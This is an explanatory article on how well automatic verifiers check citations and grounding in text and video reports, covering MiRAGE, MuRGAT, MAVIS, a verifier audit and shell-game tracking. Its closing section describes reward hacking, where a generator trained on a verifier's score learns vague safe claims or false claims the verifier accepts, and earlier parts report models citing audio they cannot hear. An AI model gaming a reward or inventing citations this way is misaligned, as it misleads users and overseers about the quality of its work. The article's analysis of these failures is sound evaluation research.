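### Agreement with people on text reports

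Martin, Walden and colleagues tested MiRAGE by comparing its ranking of systems with people's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems. If the two rankings put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The paper multiplies tau by 100, and the figures below use the same scale.

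The text reports came from a contest described by Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*. Thirteen teams submitted 61 sets of reports based on news stories in four languages. For 34 requests, assessors judged whether each cited document fully supported the sentence that cited it.

MiRAGE's citation precision had a tau of 79.2 with the assessors' scores, so the two put about 90% of pairs in the same order. Auto-ARGUE, an older metric that checks whole sentences, reached 66.3. Martin, Walden and colleagues attribute MiRAGE's higher score to atomic claims, but MiRAGE also used Qwen3.5 as its verifier, whereas the Auto-ARGUE scores apparently came from the much older Llama 3 70B. With CLUE as its verifier, MiRAGE reached 71.3.

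The assessors' scores also come partly from a model. An error in assigning the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 citation labels missing, and Lawrie and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to fill them in. On 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, its precision and recall were both about 81%. Counting every missing label as supported instead gave a ranking with a tau of only 48 against the one based on GPT-5 Mini's labels, so the ranking depends on how the missing labels are filled in.

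The tau of 79.2 measures system-level agreement, on scores averaged over many reports. Item-level agreement, on a single claim or report, is usually lower. For Auto-ARGUE's citation score, Lawrie and colleagues found a tau of 66.3 between systems but a Pearson correlation of 0.44 on individual topics. The difference is larger than it looks, because a tau of 66.3 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.86 if the scores are normally distributed.

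Tau also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Auto-ARGUE marked 96% of one system's sentences as supported, while the assessors marked 56%. A metric can therefore rank systems fairly well and still badly overstate how much of each report is supported.

### Agreement on video: three systems and ten topics

The test on video was much smaller. Martin, Walden and colleagues compared three versions of one report-writing system on 10 topics from WikiVideo, the collection that Martin, Kriz and colleagues built from videos of news events. One version wrote without any videos, one received the right videos, and one had to search for them. Annotators watched each topic's videos and marked which claims in the reports the videos supported. The table shows the tau between these grounding judgements and MiRAGE's scores.

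| Automatic score | Verifier: Qwen3.5 | Verifier: CLUE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information precision, all videos on the topic | 73.3 | 20.0 |
| Information precision, reference | −6.7 | 6.7 |
| Citation precision, cited videos | 26.7 | −6.7 |
| Citation precision, reference | −20.0 | 6.7 |

Three systems form three pairs, so without ties the tau for one topic can only be 100, 33.3, −33.3 or −100. The values in the table must therefore be averages over topics. Over 10 topics, an average of 73.3 means Qwen3.5 and the annotators agreed on the order of 26 of the 30 pairs, and −6.7 means they agreed on 14. Random rankings would give an average between about −40 and 40 95% of the time, so only the 73.3 is clearly different from chance.

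That result supports checking the videos themselves to find ungrounded claims. But the comparison was fairly easy, since one of the three versions had no videos. The result also depended on the verifier, and agreement fell to 18 of 30 pairs with CLUE.

It may also depend on which videos the verifier receives. RAGAS, another older metric, has a score that works almost like MiRAGE's information precision. Martin, Walden and colleagues computed this score with the same verdict function, but only on the videos each version had used, and its tau was 3.0. Either the choice of videos matters a lot, or the result was largely due to chance.

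These figures don't directly measure whether MiRAGE can detect a wrong citation to a video, because the annotators judged whether any of a topic's videos supported a claim, not whether the cited video did. A claim with the wrong citation could count as grounded, which may be one reason citation precision was only 26.7.

### What overall ratings miss

Three other annotators rated each WikiVideo report from 1 to 5 for overall quality. These ratings had an average tau of 11.9 with the human grounding judgements, which is within the range expected by chance. Human checks of claims against the reference agreed with the quality ratings much better, at 65.7.

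The rating instructions probably explain much of this difference, because they told annotators to judge factual accuracy and completeness by comparing the report with the reference article. BERTScore, which measures only a report's similarity to the reference, had a tau of 69.2 with the ratings, higher than any of MiRAGE's automatic scores. An overall rating collected this way is weak evidence of whether the videos support the report.

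This makes the results on a newer dataset, WikiVideo-25, hard to interpret, because its only human scores are overall ratings. *Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest behind the dataset. Four teams entered 16 systems, and three people judged the reports for 19 queries. The events are all from 2025 so that systems could not write about them from memory. Nearly half of the videos are footage without professional narration or editing.

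With Qwen3.5 as the verifier, information precision had a tau of 16.1 with the human ratings when checked against the reference and 5.0 when checked against the videos. For citation precision checked against the videos, tau was −33.1, so it tended to reverse the human ranking. Each coefficient is based on only 11 systems, and random rankings of so few systems often give values anywhere between −46 and 46.

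Martin, Zhang and colleagues trace the mismatch to systems that report when the videos don't answer a question. Some queries came from people who had seen only the videos' titles, so the videos might not contain the answer. Judges liked reports that acknowledged this, but a verifier finds no support in a video for a sentence such as "The videos don't give the number of injured." The top-rated system, a version of MARQUIS that answers a series of questions, had a citation precision of only 27%.

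The contest's published scores support this explanation. Across the 16 systems and the organisers' baseline, the tau between the human score and citation precision is about 1. Without MARQUIS's four question-answering versions, it rises to 45. For the 13 remaining systems, a tau of 45 is only just outside the range expected by chance, and the evidence is weaker still because the systems to leave out were chosen after the results were known.

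A version of MARQUIS that uses CLUE to filter its claims had the highest citation precision, 64%. CLUE also produced the contest's MiRAGE verdicts, so this version had already removed many claims that CLUE would reject in scoring.

### MuRGAT: citing a moment

If a citation points to an hour-long video without giving a time, the reader may have to watch the whole video to check it. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, require models to cite a type of evidence and a time, such as "(audio, 0:42–0:46)". A model answers a multiple-choice question about a video, explains its reasoning, and adds citations as it writes.

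Some sentences in an answer, such as "Therefore, option B is wrong," shouldn't need a citation because they are conclusions that no frame can show. MuRGAT therefore first uses a language model to keep only the sentences that describe something a viewer could see or hear. Coverage is the share of these sentences that have at least one citation.

A language model then splits the sentences with citations into atomic claims, each of which inherits its sentence's citations. The verifier answers two questions about them:

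- Recall is the share of claims that the cited segments, taken together, fully support.
- Precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their claims.

MuRGAT's recall corresponds to MiRAGE's citation precision, despite the different name. MuRGAT's precision, which has no counterpart in MiRAGE, lowers the score of a model that attaches many timestamps when few of them are right.

In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a sentence says that a graph defines repulsive forces as positive, and it cites four seconds of speech and one frame. The sentence yields two claims with two citations each. The cited segments support both claims, so recall is 100%, but one claim doesn't need the frame, so precision is 75%. F1 is 86%. The final score is F1 multiplied by coverage, so if the answer had cited sources for only half its observable sentences, it would score 43%.

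### How often single verdicts are right

To test the verifier, Wan and colleagues had people annotate 80 answers from four models to the same 20 questions. The annotations produced 917 test judgements on whether cited segments supported a claim. The table shows F1 scores for three models, each with three prompts.

| Model | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning, then verdict, in a fixed format |
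| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72.9 | 70.3 | 71.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 65.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 69.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 |

Gemini-3-Flash did worse than Gemini-2.5-Flash with every prompt, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Asking for reasoning first helped Gemini-3-Pro but not the two Flash models, though most of these changes are small enough to be chance. The open model Qwen3-Omni scored no higher than 58.7.

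An F1 of 73.1 suggests that roughly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, although the exact share depends on the mix of labels. Two annotators gave the same answer 86.1% of the time, so people don't fully agree on these judgements either. For precision, annotators ticked only the segments that were strictly necessary, whereas the verifier checked whether each segment supported the claim on its own. If a claim needs both the picture and the sound, neither is enough alone, so the verifier and the annotator would give different answers even if both were correct.

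Wan and colleagues also reviewed 50 of the finished pipeline's verdicts themselves and agreed with 47. This is much better than expected from the F1 scores, but the sample is small and may have contained easier cases, so the 917 judgements are stronger evidence.

### How the total can still agree with people

Across the 80 answers, MuRGAT's score had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the score calculated from human labels, even though many of the verdicts were wrong.

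The first is averaging. Suppose a verifier judges 75% of both supported and unsupported claims correctly, and each answer contains 20 claims. A real difference of 10 points between two answers then appears as 5 points on average, by the formula in the first section. Random errors add noise of about 10 points to each answer's score. If the share of supported claims varies between answers with a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured and true shares have a correlation of 0.79. For single claims, half of them supported, the correlation is 0.50. Averaging over many answers by the same model removes more noise, but it can't remove errors that consistently favour one model.

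The second is coverage, and it probably matters more here.

| Part of the score | Pearson correlation with people |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | 0.97 |
| Attribution precision | 0.65 |
| Attribution recall | 0.59 |
| Total score | 0.86 |

Coverage depends on the filter and on whether a sentence has a citation, not on the verifier. It ranges from 36% to 85% across models on the annotated answers, and MuRGAT multiplies by it to get the total score. Much of the agreement therefore comes from counting citations, and the 0.86 is a poor measure of whether MuRGAT can distinguish good citations from bad ones. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.59 measure this better.

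The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.91 for the 0.84. The calculation treats the answers as independent, but they share 20 questions, so the real interval is probably wider. Wan and colleagues also report that MuRGAT ranks models in the same order as people do, for a tau of 100, while a version using GPT-5 swaps the top two and gets 33. A single swap gives a tau of 33 only when three models are ranked, and two random rankings of three models have a one in six chance of matching.

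### Where the citations fail

Wan and colleagues then used the automatic score on 100 new questions from each of two datasets. WorldSense mostly tests visual and audio perception, while Video-MMMU uses educational videos and requires more reasoning. Models added citations either while answering or in a second pass.

| Dataset and model | When it cited | Coverage | Attribution F1 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
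| WorldSense, Gemini-3-Flash | While answering | 95.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| WorldSense, Gemini-3-Flash | Afterwards | 95.1 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| WorldSense, Gemini-3-Pro | While answering | 78.3 | 64.9 | 51.7 |
| WorldSense, Gemini-3-Pro | Afterwards | 97.0 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| Video-MMMU, Gemini-3-Flash | While answering | 88.2 | 64.5 | 56.9 |
| Video-MMMU, Gemini-3-Flash | Afterwards | 87.9 | 47.2 | 44.1 |
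| Video-MMMU, Gemini-3-Pro | While answering | 63.4 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Video-MMMU, Gemini-3-Pro | Afterwards | 68.0 | 43.7 | 36.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash both got 86.0% of the Video-MMMU questions right when citing as they answered, but Gemini-3-Pro scored 15 points lower on MuRGAT. The two parts of the score show that Gemini-3-Pro lost points because it left more sentences uncited, while the citations it gave were slightly better than Gemini-3-Flash's. This seems to contradict Wan and colleagues' interpretation of the gap, which is that stronger models answer from memory and invent citations to match.

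Adding citations in a second pass helped on WorldSense but sharply lowered citation quality on Video-MMMU. There, the second pass often attached reasoning steps to unrelated moments in the video. In one example, a sentence about the current in a circuit correctly cited the frame showing an oscilloscope, but the second pass added citations to introductory frames.

Wan and colleagues also had Gemini-3-Flash write a small program that finds and describes evidence before answering. On WorldSense, this raised the score by an average of 9.6 points but lowered answer accuracy by 7.4.

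Citations to sound were less reliable than citations to pictures. On Video-MMMU, the verifier judged 71.4% of Gemini-3-Flash's visual citations relevant, but only 45.7% of its audio citations. Models that can't process sound cited it anyway, and audio citations made up 31.6% of Qwen3-VL-Thinking's citations on Video-MMMU. On WorldSense, the verifier accepted 58.5% of the 58 audio citations from Qwen3-VL-Instruct, which also can't process sound. The model may have inferred some sounds correctly from the picture, but the verifier may also have been too lenient.

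A citation can be rejected even when the claim it supports is true. In one case from the annotated answers, two models reported a singer's introduction to a song, a remark that lasts a second and a half. Gemini-3-Pro's citation failed because it covered only 0:06, while Gemini-2.5-Flash passed by citing 0:06–0:07.

Other failures were more serious. For another clip, Gemini-2.5-Flash described one man speaking into a microphone and scored 47%, while Gemini-3-Pro described two men sitting at a table with microphones and scored 9%. Wan and colleagues found that the larger model often merged several shots into a scene that no single cited frame could support.

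### MAVIS: which kind of model should check a citation?

Song, Park and Kim (2026), in *MAVIS*, compared text, image and multimodal verifiers as citation checkers. They were building a dataset of long answers to questions about photos, with citations to web pages and images. A search returned about 43 documents per answer, and they needed a model to discard those that didn't support the answer's facts. They tested six candidate models on a small set they had labelled themselves.

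| Verifier | Type | F1 on text | F1 on images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, 184 million parameters | Trained NLI classifier | 41.4 | – |
| Flan-T5 verifier, 11 billion | Trained text verifier | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | General language model, prompted | 53.7 | – |
| OFA, 470 million | Trained visual entailment model | – | 23.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 8 billion | Model trained to score answers about images | – | 50.1 |
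| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | General vision-language model, prompted | 45.0 | 49.6 |

A general language model did best on text, ahead of two models trained for entailment. On images, the general multimodal model scored half a point below the best model, so using one model for both text and images would have lowered accuracy mainly on text.

These F1 scores aren't comparable to MuRGAT's much higher 73.1. Most search results probably don't support the fact being checked, and F1 is low when supported cases are rare. If 10% of documents support a fact, a verifier that accepts 80% of those and 15% of the rest has a balanced accuracy of 82.5% but an F1 of only 51.

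Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score finished answers. Over 600 answers, its scores for whether the citations supported the text had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with people's scores. Some of these answers were based only on text documents and some only on images, and the text-based answers were much better supported. GPT-4o, for example, scored 73.4 with text and 37.1 with images. A judge that could only tell these two groups apart would still agree fairly well with people, so GPT-4.1's correlation within either group is probably lower.

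When text and image documents were mixed, having models describe each document before they saw the question raised the average score for image citations from 26.8% to 56.0%. GPT-4.1 still checked the answers against the original images, so the gain didn't come from replacing the evidence with easier text. The result supports the reasoning behind GroundedVQA's blind captions.

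## How the choice of false claims changes a video verifier's score

A verifier's score depends on which false claims it has to reject. DualFact's false facts were probably easier to spot than a captioner's real mistakes. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) measured this effect by giving the same models different kinds of false claims about the same videos. They also varied whether a model wrote out its reasoning before its verdict.

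### Wrong at the start or wrong in the middle

One task is a shell game. A ball starts under one of three cups, and pairs of cups then swap places four or six times. The video is a short series of drawings. The first shows where the ball is, each middle drawing marks a swap with an arrow and a printed label, and the last hides the ball. The claim lists the ball's positions from start to finish.

Suppose the ball starts on the left, and the swaps are left–middle, middle–right, left–right and left–middle again.

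| List | Start | Swap 1 | Swap 2 | Swap 3 | Swap 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | left | middle | right | left | middle |
| Wrong start | right | right | middle | middle | left |
| Wrong middle | left | right | middle | left | middle |

The list with the wrong start, which Weng and Huang call a visible-start negative, follows the real swaps but begins under the wrong cup, so a verifier can reject it from the first drawing alone. The list with the wrong middle, which they call an endpoint-matched negative, begins and ends correctly but shows where the ball would go if the same swaps came in another order. It breaks no rule of the game, so a verifier has to follow the swaps to reject it. Weng and Huang built a second task in the same way, with three switches that flip on and off.

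Six open models scored each list separately, without writing any reasoning. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the correct list scored higher than the false one, so guessing gives 0.50. The table shows the four models that Weng and Huang used throughout.

| Model | Cups, wrong start | Cups, wrong middle | Switches, wrong start | Switches, wrong middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
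| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The paper's main result is that scores fall from 0.85–0.96 to 0.46–0.58. These ranges exclude GLM on switches and Molmo on cups, because the paper counted a combination of model and task only if it met several conditions, including a clear drop. The size of the fall is therefore partly a result of this selection. But no model, whether counted or excluded, did clearly better than guessing on cups or switches when only the middle was wrong. The margins of error are about ±0.18, so some models may have a weak ability that the test couldn't detect. The other two models, Kimi-VL and Aria, were close to guessing even when the start was wrong.

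### Two videos, the same two claims

A win rate near 0.50 could mean that a model can't follow the swaps, or only that it can't do so when it has to answer immediately. To find out which, Weng and Huang made 60 pairs of videos for a "truth-switch" test. The videos in each pair have identical first and last drawings and contain the same events in a different order. For each video, the verifier must choose between the same two lists, marked A and B, one correct for the first video and the other for the second. Because the text is the same both times, a model can get both videos right only if the drawings change its answer.

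Paired success is the share of pairs in which the model gets both videos right. Guessing separately on each video gives 25%. Always answering A gives 0%, even though A is right for half of the videos.

Weng and Huang first used a direct verdict, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B before it writes anything. Accuracy on single videos was 49–53%, close to chance, but the models judged both videos in a pair correctly only 2–9% of the time because they mostly gave both the same answer. At 50% accuracy, pairs with two right answers are exactly as common as pairs with two wrong ones. If 9% of pairs have two right answers and 9% have two wrong ones, the model gave both videos the same answer in the other 82%. In an earlier version of the test, GLM answered A to all 240 requests.

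The researchers then asked for a brief written rationale before the answer.

| Model | Paired success, direct | Paired success, after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.17% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.17% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 5.00% | 70% |
| Molmo2 8B | 1.67% | 25% |

Three of the models could therefore follow the swaps after all. Molmo only reached the accuracy expected from guessing, so reasoning apparently made it repeat the same answer less often but did not help it track the ball.

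The gain came from the reasoning. When the models' answers were limited to eight tokens, paired success stayed at 2–16%. Weng and Huang also cut off the rationales at different points and read the verdict there. Qwen, GLM and InternVL were still below 20% after 64 tokens but reached 62–84% after 256.

How much text a model writes also affects its score. In an earlier run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 31 of Qwen's 240 responses broke off before the answer, and its paired success was 75% instead of 100%. When prompted for a concise answer without an explanation, InternVL still wrote about 3,100 tokens and reached 95%, compared with 70% with a brief rationale.

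### The step that direct verdicts miss

Weng and Huang replaced the drawings with text to find where direct verdicts fail. One version listed the ball's starting position and the swaps, and another listed the ball's position after every swap. The table gives paired success.

| Evidence | Direct, all four models | Reasoning: Qwen | GLM | InternVL | Molmo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawings | 2–9% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 25% |
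| List of swaps | 10–12.5% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 38% |
| List of positions | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The list of positions is the correct claim written out, so a model only has to compare two lists. The list of swaps removes the need to read the drawings, but direct verdicts still failed on it because the models did not work out where the ball was after each swap. With reasoning, InternVL lost about 21 points to misreading the drawings, while Molmo still lost 52.5 points to errors in working out the positions from the swaps.

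A model's design partly explains why tracking the swaps is hard without writing down intermediate steps. Each swap rearranges what the previous one left, but a model that gives its verdict directly has only one pass through a fixed number of layers. Liu and Lee (2026) proved in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that tracking five or more identical objects is complete for the complexity class NC¹. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem for games of every length unless it writes down intermediate steps. The proof doesn't cover three cups, for which there may be shortcuts.

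In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer shell games with a single token, then tested at which layer the ball's position became readable. That layer moved one attention layer deeper about every two swaps, and after about ten swaps no deeper layers were left. The trained model answered all the five-swap cup videos correctly but only 37% of those with 16 swaps, where guessing gives 33%. Ye and colleagues then changed the attention layers so that each one could use its own earlier output, which lets the model carry the ball's position from one group of frames to the next. The changed model answered 91% of the 16-swap videos correctly, still with a single token.

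Depth can't fully explain the direct failures in the audit, though. Weng and Huang's games have at most six swaps, and ordinary training was enough for five. Their models probably had enough layers but hadn't learned to use them for this task.

The drawings also make the task easier than real footage because every swap has a printed label and a number. When only the arrows were left, paired success after reasoning fell to 85% for Qwen, 48% for GLM and 40% for InternVL.

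### Natural video, where the verifier has to find the event

For a more realistic test, Weng and Huang used 400 videos from *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real footage. Its questions are about objects that disappear, return or change, such as what state some jars are in when a cell phone first appears. Chen, Meng and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the video, from a single frame or from shuffled frames. Weng and Huang paired one true claim per video with two kinds of false claim.

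| Claim | Wording, simplified |
| --- | --- |
| True | When the phone first shows up, the jars are partly hidden. |
| Event denial | The phone's first appearance never happens in the video. |
| Changed detail | When the phone first shows up, the jars are fully visible. |

A verifier only has to confirm that the phone appears to reject the denial. To reject the changed detail (a "content-matched negative" in the paper's terms), it has to check the jars at that moment. The verifier sees the true claim beside one of the false ones and picks the more accurate, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

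Mislabeled claims are unlikely to explain the results. Two people who weren't authors checked all 1,200 claims against the videos. For each kind of false claim, they both confirmed that the true claim was true and the false claim was false on 383 of the 400 videos.

| Model | Denial, direct | Denial, after reasoning | Changed detail, direct | Changed detail, after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
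| Qwen3-VL 32B | 66.62% | 43.12% | 65.50% | 64.12% |
| GLM-4.5V | 63.25% | 57.12% | 59.00% | 63.75% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 86.50% | 63.62% | 54.50% | 60.12% |
| Molmo2 8B | 37.50% | 32.38% | 59.38% | 53.25% |

Reasoning did not significantly help any model. It lowered Qwen's accuracy against denials by 23.50 points and InternVL's by 22.88. The smaller losses for GLM and Molmo could be due to chance, although GLM lost 19 points in its built-in thinking mode. Weng and Huang found a similar pattern on 400 pairs of short clips from another benchmark, Vinoground, where reasoning lowered all four models' accuracy against denials by 4 to 10 points and changed their accuracy on details by at most 2.3 points.

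Denials aren't difficult in themselves. When Weng and Huang added them to the tasks with drawings, reasoning raised every model's accuracy against them by 7 to 20 points. In those tasks, a drawing signals each event, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

### A missed event looks like an absent one

If a model misses an event in a real video, a denial of that event seems true. Qwen gave 440 wrong answers after reasoning about denials, and in 396 of them it concluded that the event never happened.

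One video question asks what state a blue pen is in when a wooden cabinet comes back into view. When the false option was the denial, Qwen chose it, and its explanation was that the cabinet had been visible all along and so couldn't have come back. When the false option was a changed detail, Qwen chose the true claim, but it did so using the wrong frame: it placed the cabinet's return in the very first frame and detected the pen there. Qwen had apparently missed the return both times, but only the denial was a wrong option that fitted this mistake.

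Some of the denials are reasonable given what Qwen received. In 83 videos the event is something coming back into view, and in 31 of them the 64 sampled frames don't show the return. But on the 47 videos whose frames clearly do show it, reasoning still lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 41.5%. (These figures come from slightly different settings than those in the table.)

Weng and Huang also asked Qwen about those 47 returns without offering any claims to choose from. It confirmed 32% of them in a concise answer and 55% after reasoning, so reasoning helped it find events. Since Qwen confirmed only a third of the returns in a concise answer, its direct accuracy of 85.1% probably didn't come from seeing them. It may have preferred the true claims because the objects they mention are in the frames. If so, part of the accuracy Qwen lost when it reasoned had not come from recognizing the events.

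Asking Qwen for a rationale lowered its accuracy against denials even before it wrote one, so the written reasoning isn't the only cause of its drop. Its accuracy was 61.75% when the prompt asked for a concise answer, and 48.00% when the prompt asked for a rationale but the researchers read the verdict before Qwen had written any of the rationale. InternVL's drop came from writing the rationale, since its accuracy fell from 79.88% before the rationale to 61.25% after it.

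### What the models score without the video

Weng and Huang repeated the direct verdicts without any video frames. This claim-only test is especially useful here because the two false claims are worded so differently.

| Model | Denial, video | Denial, no video | Changed detail, video | Changed detail, no video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 66.62% | 8.25% | 65.50% | 55.88% |
| GLM-4.5V | 63.25% | 51.00% | 59.00% | 57.75% |
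| InternVL3.5 38B | 86.50% | 74.62% | 54.50% | 53.63% |
| Molmo2 8B | 37.50% | 37.38% | 59.38% | 54.00% |

InternVL scores highest when the false claims are denials, but it gets 74.62% even without the video. It tends to choose a claim that describes an event over one that denies it, which is usually correct in this test. Without the video, Qwen almost always chooses the denial, so it scores far below chance. Adding the video raises Qwen's accuracy by 58 points and InternVL's by 12. When the false claims change a detail instead, the video adds about 10 points for Qwen and less than 1 for InternVL.

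InternVL's no-video figures are somewhat uncertain because, without frames, the model put only 71% of its probability on the letters A and B combined for the denials. But when Weng and Huang read its scores at an earlier position, where the two letters had all of the probability, it still got 66.75% without the video and 81.62% with it.

Shuffling the frames changed direct accuracy by at most 5.6 points for any model. This is surprisingly little, because the benchmark's filter was meant to keep only questions that depend on frame order. The models may reach most of their correct verdicts from the general visual content, without following the events.

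### Picking a verifier with the wrong test

A developer would normally pick the verifier with the highest test score. Weng and Huang simulated this choice with eight candidates, the four models with and without reasoning. They picked the candidate that was most accurate on 320 of the videos, then measured its accuracy on changed details in the other 80. They did this 100 times with different splits of the videos.

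Picking the verifier by accuracy on denials always selected InternVL with direct verdicts, which got 54.13% on changed details. Picking by accuracy on changed details always selected Qwen, usually with direct verdicts, and it got 63.01%. Using denials to pick the verifier therefore lowered accuracy on changed details by 8.88 points, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 15.3. The size of the drop depends on the candidates and the videos. It was 4.50 points among only the four versions with reasoning, and 4.75 points on a separate split into two halves of 200 videos. Neither drop differs significantly from zero.

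Changed details are the right test if they resemble the mistakes that the verifier will have to catch. To check this, Weng and Huang had a model outside the comparison, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answer the benchmark's questions. People then labelled 100 of its wrong answers. Of these, 73 had a wrong detail, 3 denied the event and 24 had other errors.

Denials are probably rare because the questions already assume that the event happened. A model asked about the jars when the phone shows up is unlikely to answer that there is no phone. A captioner isn't given such a question and may describe an event that never happened. Neither kind of false claim tests for that error, because both concern events that did happen.

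The choice of test also affects how much a verifier improves another model's output. Qwen2.5-VL wrote five answers to each question, and each verifier reranked them by scoring each answer separately and keeping the one with the highest score. The ranges in the table come from answers whose correctness is unknown.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| First answer, no verifier | 44.00% |
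| Molmo | 46.50% |
| InternVL, best on denials | 47.79–48.54% |
| GLM | 50.50–50.75% |
| Qwen, best on changed details | 53.25–53.50% |
| A perfect verifier | 72.25–72.50% |

Reranking with Qwen gained 9 to 10 points over the first answer, compared with 4 to 5 for InternVL. A developer who picked a verifier by its score on denials would have lost about half of the gain. Qwen's gain was still only about a third of what a perfect verifier would have achieved. These results come from one generator and one set of videos, and the 95% interval for the difference between Qwen and InternVL runs from about 1 to 9 points.

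### Stronger models

The audit covers only mid-sized open models, but other researchers have tested stronger ones on related tasks. Liu and Lee made shell-game videos in which identical cups move and no arrows mark the swaps. In March 2026, every model they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored near the 33% expected from guessing. By November, Ye and colleagues had much better results on the same videos and had added longer games. The last column of the table uses still images, one for each swap.

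| Model | 5 swaps | 16 swaps | 50 swaps, still images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 32% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | 84% | 78% | 97% |

Frontier models therefore have the same weakness when they answer directly, and reasoning largely removes it in short games. The Claude comparison also involves two different versions of the model. The models had to find the ball here instead of checking a list of its positions, but a model that can find the ball can probably also check the list.

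Liu and Lee also found that the choice of videos can inflate a score, much as the choice of false claims does. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on cup games from the Perception Test, a benchmark of filmed scenes. In some of these clips, the cups are transparent or look different from one another, and in others nobody moves them. The model scored 31% on the clips with three identical cups and at least one swap.

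For real footage, evidence from stronger models supports the audit's conclusion that the main difficulty is finding the event. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,500 questions that require following a whole video, such as how many pages someone turns. People scored 90.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4. Raising the model's thinking level from low to high changed its score to 43.9. On three simple animated tasks, leading models made no mistakes when given a written list of the events, but did no better than guessing when given videos longer than ten seconds. More than half of the failures Yu and colleagues examined came from misrecognizing events, and few came from updating the state incorrectly.

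Unlike the audit, the full TOC-Bench includes questions about an object or event that never appears, where the right answer is to reject the premise. GPT-5.5 got 42.8% of these right and Grok 4.3 got 53.8%, compared with 89.5% for people and 25% for guessing. These figures are from May 2026 and those of Yu and colleagues are from June, so neither set covers the newest models. Results can change quickly. On the five-swap cup games, for example, they went from guessing to 96% in eight months.

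## Training a generator to satisfy the verifier

Developers can also use a verifier's score as the reward when they train a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, the verifier scores them, and training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This changes what the generator writes, whereas reranking only selects among answers it would have written anyway.

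The score can rise without the answers getting better. The generator may learn to make claims that are easy to support, such as vague, obvious or irrelevant ones. The verifier then judges every claim correctly, and the problem is what the score measures. The generator may also learn to make the kinds of false claims that the verifier accepts. A better reward formula can fix the first problem, but the second requires a better verifier.

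### Two safe claims against nine true ones

Suppose a user asks for a scientist's biography. One answer contains ten claims, nine true and one with a wrong date. Another contains only two, that the person was a scientist and that they lived in Europe, and both are true. The table shows each answer's score under four rewards, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes. *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims.

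| Reward | Two safe claims | Nine true, one false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *S*/*T* | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *S*/(*T* + 1) | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| *S*/(*T* + 1) + 0.1 ln(1 + *S*) | 0.78 | 1.05 |

The short answer wins under the first two rewards. The third reward adds 1 to the denominator, which reverses the order, but an answer with five safe claims would still beat the longer answer, 0.83 to 0.82. Padding the longer answer with ten true claims about the history of science, which the user didn't ask for, would raise its score under the third reward to 0.90.

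### Summaries rewarded for entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters read the article and the summary and supplied the reward. To stop the model from forgetting how to summarize, they also penalized it for moving away from its starting point. Over a whole summary, the reward adds up to

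*R* = (1 − *α*) ln *P*(entailment) + *α* ln(*P*₀ / *P*₁)

where *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities that the original model and the current one give to the summary. Suppose a new wording raises the probability of entailment from 0.5 to 1, but the current model is 100 times as likely to write it as the original was. With *α* = 0.1, the gain of 0.62 exceeds the penalty of 0.46. With *α* = 0.2, the gain is 0.55 and the penalty 0.92, so the change doesn't pay.

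| | Before | *α* = 0.2 | *α* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries the classifier accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People find the summary supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People find it covers what matters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words also in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

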